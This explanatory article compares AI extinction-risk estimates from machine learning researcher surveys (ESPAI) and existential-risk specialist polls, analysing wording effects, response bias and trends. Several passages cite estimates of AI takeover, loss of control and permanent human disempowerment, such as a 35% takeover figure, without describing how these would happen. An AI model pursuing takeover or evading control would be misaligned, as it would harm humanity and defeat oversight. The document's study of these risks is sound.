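# Estimates of AI extinction risk by machine learning researchers and by existential-risk specialists

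## What did AI Impacts ask machine learning researchers, and what did they answer?

Two groups of people have repeatedly estimated the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. Machine learning researchers, defined here as people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, in any field, have given a median answer near 5% since 2016. Existential-risk specialists, who study or work to reduce risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, give higher estimates, with a median of 25% in a February 2026 poll. It is less clear whether the two groups were answering the same question and whether their views have moved together over time. Some people also belong to both groups, such as safety researchers who publish at machine learning conferences, and may be included in either kind of poll.

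Most of the evidence on machine learning researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led it each time. People cite its results as both medians and means, which can differ widely.

Suppose five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 55%. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 70 ÷ 5, or 14%, and most of it comes from the 55% answer. If that answer fell to 30%, the mean would drop to 9% and the median would stay at 5%. These answers are invented, but their medians and means match those ESPAI found in 2022 and 2023.

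### Who received the survey

For the 2016 wave, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied, or 21% (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences. Another team wanted to survey the same population, so the two teams split the researchers at random. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 and 738 replied, or 17%, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

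In October 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It looked for the email address of everyone who had published at any of the six in 2022. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people who answered at least one question, or 15% of the working addresses. The sample nearly quadrupled because the mailing list grew, although the response rate fell slightly.

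The wider pool of participants could have made the 2023 results less comparable with those from earlier years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

To avoid a skewed sample, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept its invitations vague. Respondents in 2016 received a financial reward, and in 2022 the team settled on $50 after some experimenting. In 2023 it first tested the payment by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied so much more often that AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The invitations did not mention risk. The 2016 email left out the survey's content and goals, and the 2023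 email gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

An email that mentioned human extinction would attract people who worry about it and put off people who find the worry silly. Recipients could still find out more, since the 2023 emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves. AI Impacts has had to defend its sample against critics who suspect that respondents were unusually worried.

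The survey software gives each person a random selection of the questions, which kept the 2023 survey to a median of about 16 minutes. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Because the selection is random, the few hundred people who see a given question are a fair sample of everyone who took part. The team can also give two wordings of one question to comparable groups and see whether the wording alone changes the answers. In 2023 every respondent got the question about long-run outcomes described below, and nearly all then got one of three versions of a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

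### The "extremely bad" question

The long-run question is about a hypothetical technology that ESPAI calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider what is feasible, whether or not people would adopt it. Grace and colleagues adapted this definition from an earlier survey with a lower bar, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human.

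ESPAI then tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asks how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are a moderately good outcome, a roughly neutral one and a moderately bad one. The 2022 and 2023 surveys reused the wording given on the page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so the three sets of answers are directly comparable in that respect.

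Because the question assumes that HLMI will exist, someone who doubts that anybody will ever build it must still answer as though somebody had. Turning an answer into a plain forecast requires multiplying it by the chance that HLMI ever arrives. A respondent who answers 5% and thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing is committed to a 4% chance that it exists and turns out extremely badly. The question doesn't cover a disaster caused by a weaker system that arrives before HLMI. It also sets no deadline, so "the long run" can cover centuries.

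Extinction is only an example of the worst outcome, so a respondent may have been thinking of something else, such as a permanent tyranny. Grace (2023) guesses in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that much of the probability is for disasters on the scale of extinction, because the more direct question produced similar median answers.

The results for "extremely bad" in the three published waves are these:

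| Wave | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | Gave 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 9% | not reported | not reported |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 25% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | not reported (36% at most) |

The 2016 median comes from the 2017 paper, and AI Impacts reported the 2016 mean later, with the 2022 results. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36% can have given the worst outcome zero probability.

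### Why the median stayed at 5%

The three identical medians over seven years are weaker evidence of settled opinion than they seem, because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than 5%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. The remaining fifth lay between, most of them presumably at exactly 5%. As long as the middle respondent is one of those who answered 5%, opinion can shift a good deal on either side without changing the median. In 2022, 48% answered 10% or higher, and if another three respondents in every hundred had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%.

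The means shifted more. Adding the two bad outcomes together, respondents gave them 23% on average in 2016, 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. At the other end, the median for "extremely good" fell by half between 2016 and 2022, from 20% to 10%, and stayed there. Researchers had grown gloomier by 2022, then, and recovered only part of the way a year later. (The means for the five outcomes add up to 100%, give or take rounding. The medians do not, because a different person may stand in the middle for each outcome; in 2022 they came to only 60%.)

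The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% in a single year, and the reason is unclear. Chance variation in who replied is an unlikely explanation, since 559 people answered the question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If their answers varied about as much as answers to the more direct extinction question, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, the mean of 559 answers would typically be off by about one point. A difference in who finished the survey is a more plausible explanation. More than a quarter of respondents dropped out before the end in 2022, compared with one in twenty in 2023, and those who finished in 2022 may have been more or less worried than those who left. The fall is more puzzling because respondents' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years closer over the same period.

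A 2019 survey from outside the series found a lower median. Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 survey, and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. The 524 who took part gave a median of 2% for "extremely bad". AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so the lower figure does not show that researchers became less worried in 2019 and more worried again by 2022. But the difference does suggest that the median of 5% depends partly on how ESPAI asks the question. AI Impacts was initially cautious about its own 2016 result, saying it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something".

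### How widely researchers disagree

Grace explains that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle of the range sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, though people sometimes take it to mean that one researcher in twenty expects disaster. Few researchers gave answers very close to the median. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no probability, nearly half gave it 10% or more, and only about 27% fell in between. The share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

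The most comparable figure for 2023 uses a lower threshold. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that one participant in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. If that share is right, at most one in ten gave 50% or more, but the figure doesn't show how many did.

Seniority, sector and place of study explain little of the disagreement. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations, 56% among those with more than 10,000, and 48% among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field. The median estimate was 5% in both industry and academia, and it was the same for people who had studied in Asia and in North America.

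A typical respondent in 2023 seems to have been unsure whether HLMI would turn out very well, very badly or somewhere in between. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

People can therefore quote the same survey for opposite purposes. It is fair to report that two thirds of AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected more good than harm. It is also fair to report that more than a third, including many of the same people, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, provided the reader knows that the question assumed HLMI and offered extinction as an example.

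### The 2024 wave

The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version followed in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, together with a fuller account of the 2022 wave. By then AI Impacts had also carried out the 2024 survey and was describing its results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them since. The latest available figures in the series therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

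## How much do the answers depend on the wording and on who replied?

ESPAI's more direct question is about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One of its three versions gives the cause as future AI advances and sets no time limit. Another gives the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third, added in 2023, is also about future AI advances but covers only the next 100 years. No version is conditional on HLMI existing, so the answers need no discounting for the chance that it never exists.

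Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022: median, mean (respondents) | 2023: median, mean (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

Answers to both older versions barely changed in a year, so the fall in the mean for "extremely bad" over the same period probably doesn't mean that respondents became less worried in general.

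### The narrower risk that got the higher number

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A government or terrorist group could also use AI to kill on purpose. The chance of disaster from AI advances of any kind must therefore be at least as high as the chance of disaster from loss of control. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

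Different people answered each version, so the survey doesn't show that anyone held both views, which would be inconsistent. Since the software assigned the versions at random, the gap must come from the wording or from chance. Chance could explain the 2022 gap, because the means were about five points apart and groups of about 150 can differ by that much at random. In 2023 the means were only three points apart, but with far more respondents that is nearly three times the typical chance error. The gap also ran in the same direction in both years. It is almost certainly a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its meaning.

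Naming a mechanism may have made extinction seem more likely by giving people a story to picture. Psychologists have long known that people can judge a detailed story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI.

The wording had a smaller effect than the doubled median suggests, and the mean rose by only a fifth. In the loss-of-control version, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with at least 41% in each of the other versions. Because people favour round numbers, a shift by at most one respondent in ten was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

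Wording affected ESPAI respondents' answers about dates far more than their answers about extinction. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every *task*, by 2047. When the question covered every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Adding a 100-year limit hardly changed the extinction estimates. Taken literally, the means put nearly nine tenths of all future extinction risk in the next century. Respondents may believe that, or they may have had a rough number in mind and paid little attention to the deadline.

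AI Impacts concludes from the three versions that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. It reasons that a narrow risk sets a minimum for a wider one, so a group that puts 5% on disaster within 100 years must put at least 5% on disaster at any time. But this rule fails when checked against the survey's own results. The answers to the loss-of-control version imply a median of at least 10% for AI advances in general, yet the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5%. The 5% figure doesn't depend on the rule, because it was the median answer to the broadest version, which had the most respondents. Still, all three versions ask for a percentage, so we can't tell from their agreement how people would have answered in a different format.

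### Percentages and "1 in X"

The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) tried two question formats on 912 college graduates, in a side study to the forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 2% (1 in 50) that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team then showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

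If machine learning researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% would mostly be a result of the format. Grace doubts this. In the AI Impacts FAQ on the survey's methods, she argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Anyone who thinks "5%" stands for a tiny number would also have to explain the many answers of 10%, 50% and so on. She adds that she knows of only one case where the effect was found, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. If considering other rare events lowered estimates, people who had thought hard about advanced AI should already give lower numbers, but in ESPAI they don't.

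Her point about the high answers is the most convincing. More than four in ten respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that most of them meant one in a million. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because Karger's graduates went from 2% to 1 in 30 million. People who mean "unlikely" can also give surprisingly large numbers. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who have thought more about AI may have done so because they were worried. Thinking about AI is also a different exercise from comparing its risk with that of lightning.

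The "1 in X" answers have problems too. Karger's team changed the format and the list of examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change moved the answers. When the team later removed the rarest events from the list, several participants chose the rarest one left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here" rather than a literal 1 in 30 million. The format can also confuse readers, who may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number (*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, 2023).

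Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000.

A good forecasting record would not easily show whose estimates of small probabilities to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be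 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under a common scoring rule. A test of only rare events with known frequencies, such as fatal bee stings, would reveal the difference much sooner, but someone who does well on it may still be badly wrong about AI.

As of the September 2024 interview, Karger's team had not yet tried its format on experts. So the experiment is a good reason to distrust the precise figure of 5%, but it does not show that machine learning researchers privately believe the risk is one in millions.

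### The biggest worry and the probability

Researchers give a very different impression when nobody mentions extinction to them first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

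The team sorted the answers by topic, and 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories, but some of those answers may have come from people with similar fears. Including all of them would bring the total to at most 8.4%.

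This result is compatible with a median of 5% on ESPAI, because people may worry most about something other than the worst outcome they think possible. Suppose a hundred researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction and regard a flood of misinformation as nearly certain. All of them might name misinformation as their main worry, and none would then name extinction, even though their median estimate for it was 5%. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI wave showed something similar, with 86% of those asked saying that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

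O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. The objection has some force, because people who answer ESPAI's question about extinction might never have raised the subject themselves, and the London survey suggests that few would have. But the London question allowed only one worry, so it can't measure how seriously people take their second or third. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence, which is harder to reconcile with their finding that 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

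### Who replied and who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that because respondents had to assume HLMI for some of them, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions gave no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction.

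These complaints are about the questions, and the one about HLMI doesn't apply to the extinction-or-disempowerment versions. But Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey have different views from people who don't. If sceptics like him decline and worried researchers take part, the median will be too high.

A 15% response rate is respectable for so large a mailing, but it doesn't rule out that the people who didn't reply hold different views. Counting only finished surveys, AI Impacts had a rate of 14%, compared with about 5% for the London survey, which offered no payment. The 85% who didn't reply wouldn't have to differ enormously from respondents to change the result. If fewer than about 49% of them would have given "extremely bad" a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for everyone contacted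 would fall below 5%. Lowering the median to zero would take a much larger difference, since over half of non-respondents would have to answer 0%, compared with at most 36% of respondents.

AI Impacts has evidence that people rarely quit the survey because of its questions. In 2023, one in twenty dropped out. Even if all of them were among the least worried, and another 5% of unworried people had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave earlier, before answering any. They see at most three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third.

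Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suggested to Scientific American that junior people would be more likely to reply. She was right, as Grace and colleagues found when they looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, people in industry at 61% and women at 66%. These gaps probably had little effect on the median, since highly cited respondents and those in industry gave much the same estimates as others, and women made up only about a tenth of each sample. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment (10%), so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall median.

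The most useful check on whether worried researchers skewed the results uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". Even if worried researchers were more likely to take part, they therefore can't account for the 5%.

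The check is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because it can exclude people who may have replied out of concern but can't add those who declined out of scepticism. AI Impacts has little evidence about these sceptics. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision, and of the twelve who used it, two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. The check also relies on the respondents who have thought least about the question, and they are especially likely to pick a round number or be influenced by the wording.

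### How much of the 5% is extinction?

Grace concedes in the FAQ that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part and checking whether answers change as more of them reply. She thinks neither problem undermines the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk.

She also concedes that it isn't clear what catastrophe respondents have in mind, which matters more for how people quote the survey. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but have lost all control over their future. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent subjugation should therefore answer 5%, and so should someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of subjugation. No version of the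 question separates extinction from disempowerment. Grace thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The headlines of January 2024, which reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, therefore overstated what the researchers had said.

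## What have existential-risk specialists estimated since 2008?

Existential-risk specialists' estimates come from one-off polls run by different people at conferences, inside a company or by email, mostly with fewer than a hundred respondents. There is no equivalent of ESPAI for this group.

### The Oxford conference of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median was 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from all causes together. Of the eight causes listed, only weapons made with molecular nanotechnology had as high a median as AI. Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the means or the number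 of respondents.

Few participants were AI specialists. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* notice describes scholars from many disciplines discussing topics such as nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology. The 5% is therefore mostly the view of people who had thought about catastrophes in general. It may also be slightly too high, because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

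Participants gave a median estimate of 5% both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing human extinction. They seem to have thought that if AI killed a billion people, it would probably kill everyone. Their estimates for an engineered pandemic differed much more, at 10% for a billion deaths and 2% for extinction.

Between 2012 and 2014, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller approached about 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%. Few of these people were existential-risk specialists in the strict sense, but the nearly threefold gap is an early sign of how much the choice of respondents affects the estimate.

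### Two polls nine months apart

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, including FHI and AI Impacts. They invited 135 people, and 75 (56%) replied. They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. They counted a catastrophe as due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Respondents gave such a catastrophe a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% at any time, and a median of 5% and a mean of 12% within 50 years.

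In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) polled people who worked on long-term AI risk. MIRI is a Californian group known for its pessimism about AI. He reached about 117 people at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two other organisations, along with some who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied (38%). He asked two questions about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", with no deadline. The first was about this happening because of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

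These two polls are the most useful pair in the series because they were only nine months apart. Clarke's team counted wars and deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that go wrong, so their question should have drawn higher answers. Yet Bensinger's median for AI systems going wrong was three times as high as their median for all these causes together, and opinion in the field is unlikely to have changed that much between the polls.

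Bensinger and one of the organisers of the 2020 survey discussed what else could explain the gap. An obvious possibility was the larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's poll, whose median estimate for AI systems going wrong was 70%. They made up five of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. But the median was still 26% when Bensinger excluded both MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer.

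The answer format may have had a larger effect. Clarke's team offered a list of percentages that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, while Bensinger asked for a number. He suspects that the many small options made low answers look normal, which fits what Karger's team found when they showed college graduates a list of rare events. Bensinger may also have raised the answers to his own survey, because he had just argued on a public forum that an analysis put the risk too low, and some of his respondents had probably read the exchange.

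Respondents could also read Bensinger's wording in very different ways. He would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, but the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many specialists use, reserves the term for the loss of most of that potential. One respondent could not tell whether to include a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and so gave an estimate between the two answers.

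Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed, but together they produced a gap of 20 percentage points between two polls of overlapping organisations, even though specialists' beliefs probably changed little. A similar gap between any other two polls is therefore poor evidence that specialists changed their minds.

The 2020 survey mainly asked what kind of existential catastrophe AI might cause, and respondents were unsure about that too. Clarke's team asked them to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The five ranged from a single hostile superintelligence to a war made worse by AI. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair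 die), and the median rating was 2.

### From 2022 to 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, produced the lowest estimate in the series. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 29 AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction, or reducing the population below 5,000, by 2100. Thirty experts gave 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Some people counted as AI experts don't work on existential risk, so this group is only roughly comparable to the others.

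The event being forecast was also much narrower than in 2020 or 2021. A future in which eight billion people live permanently under machine control would not have counted. And the experts gave some probability to futures without very advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, 23 of them gave a median of 6% for extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Experts who answered that survey had given about 2% without that condition.

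Unusually, the tournament rewarded people for careful forecasts. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the institute scored participants partly on how well they predicted each other's answers. The five AI experts who did best at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction. That could mean good judges of risk are less worried, but five people is a very small sample, and predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

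The highest estimates come from Conjecture (2023), an AI safety start-up in London that polled its own staff in April 2023. It received 23 responses, 22 of them usable for each question. For extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through human inability to control AI, the median estimate was 70% and the mean 59%. For the same outcome from AI in general, including misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10%. People who think the danger is small are unlikely to join a company founded to reduce it, so these results can't be generalized much beyond Conjecture.

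One methodological merit of Conjecture's poll is that it asked the same people both questions, with the loss-of-control question worded almost exactly as in ESPAI. The median was higher for the broader risk, unlike in ESPAI, where separate groups answered the two questions.

Other polls from these years gathered no probabilities of extinction. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts about recruitment and strategy, and 19 responded. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers, who rated statements on a five-point scale. Their ratings can't be converted into a probability of extinction, but they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

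The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held its first Summit on Existential Security in 2023. CEA supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on existential risk. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes the event as invitation-only, with about 160 professionals. CEA doesn't seem to have published a poll of the attendees' risk estimates, so there is no baseline for the poll it ran before the 2026 summit.

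### The February 2026 summit

CEA asked people attending the 2026 summit for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

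The question did not mention AI, so respondents should have included any other risks they feared, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. At least one did, explaining that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others probably had mainly AI in mind, but the 25% is only an upper limit on the median respondent's estimate of the risk from AI.

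Disempowerment may account for much of the total. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count any future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. In the discussion that followed, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so he could be quoted accurately at 35% for takeover or 9% for extinction caused by one.

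The sharpest criticism in the comments came from someone who said the summit's attendees were heavily selected for the views common around effective altruism and two of its office hubs. He guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their views, give them memos by the group's central members, poll them, and then present the results as what the field's leaders think.

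The organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but thought the memos had less influence, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, many people had probably answered before reading them, and the results showed a wide range of views. The organiser has the better case on the memos, at least for the 25% figure. The complaint was about memos that urged more work on humans using AI to seize power, and those memos would affect answers about where to spend money more than answers about the total risk.

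The point about invitations is harder to answer. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the organiser's reply had left out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. More MIRI staff and pause campaigners would probably raise the median and more academics would probably lower it, so the net effect of fuller representation is unclear. A third commenter pointed out that people who think the danger is small or distant rarely become leaders in AI safety, which would more clearly bias the median upward.

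### Public figures from individuals

In September 2026 several researchers gave estimates under their own names. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. TechSpot reports that he also described the risk from current models as low. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave "at least a 10% chance" of extinction without giving a timeframe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly",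 which need not mean extinction.

A list of such statements is weaker evidence than even a small poll, because it doesn't show how many people the statements were drawn from. Bensinger knew that 73 of the people he contacted had not responded, but nobody knows how many of Hubinger's colleagues would have said 1% if a reporter had called. Whoever compiles the list also chooses the names. Nanda spoke in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that was collecting warnings from people in the industry, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is a selection published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues the danger is extreme.

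The pressures on people who give estimates publicly also change. In 2021 Bensinger thought public estimates ran low because people who gave high ones risked sounding like cranks, and one commenter on his poll admitted to lowering their numbers in conversation. By September 2026 Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. If more specialists gave high estimates in public, that may only be because they had become more willing to state them.

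### Is there a trend?

| Date | Who replied | Event and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Conference participants (number not published) | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% | not published |
| August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI systems do not do what deployers intended, at any time | 30% | about 40% |
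| June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% | not reported |
| April 2023 | 22 staff at Conjecture | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, at any time | 80% | 71% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 5% in the top row and the 25% in the bottom row aren't directly comparable, because the 2008 figure is for AI alone and the 2026 figure is for every cause. The 2008 median for extinction from every cause was 19%, and the 2026 question added disempowerment, which could account for the remaining six points. Specialists may still have become much more worried about AI in particular, since the Oxford participants divided their concern among AI, nanotechnology, war and disease, but the two polls aren't enough to establish this.

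These polls don't establish a trend in either direction, because each asked a different question, the samples were small, and the respondents chose to take part. With 59 answers as spread out as those in 2026, chance would typically shift the mean by about three points. Differences in who was invited can shift it far more, as Conjecture's 80% shows. The polls do support the claim that many people who work on these risks put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10% or more when the definition includes outcomes short of extinction.

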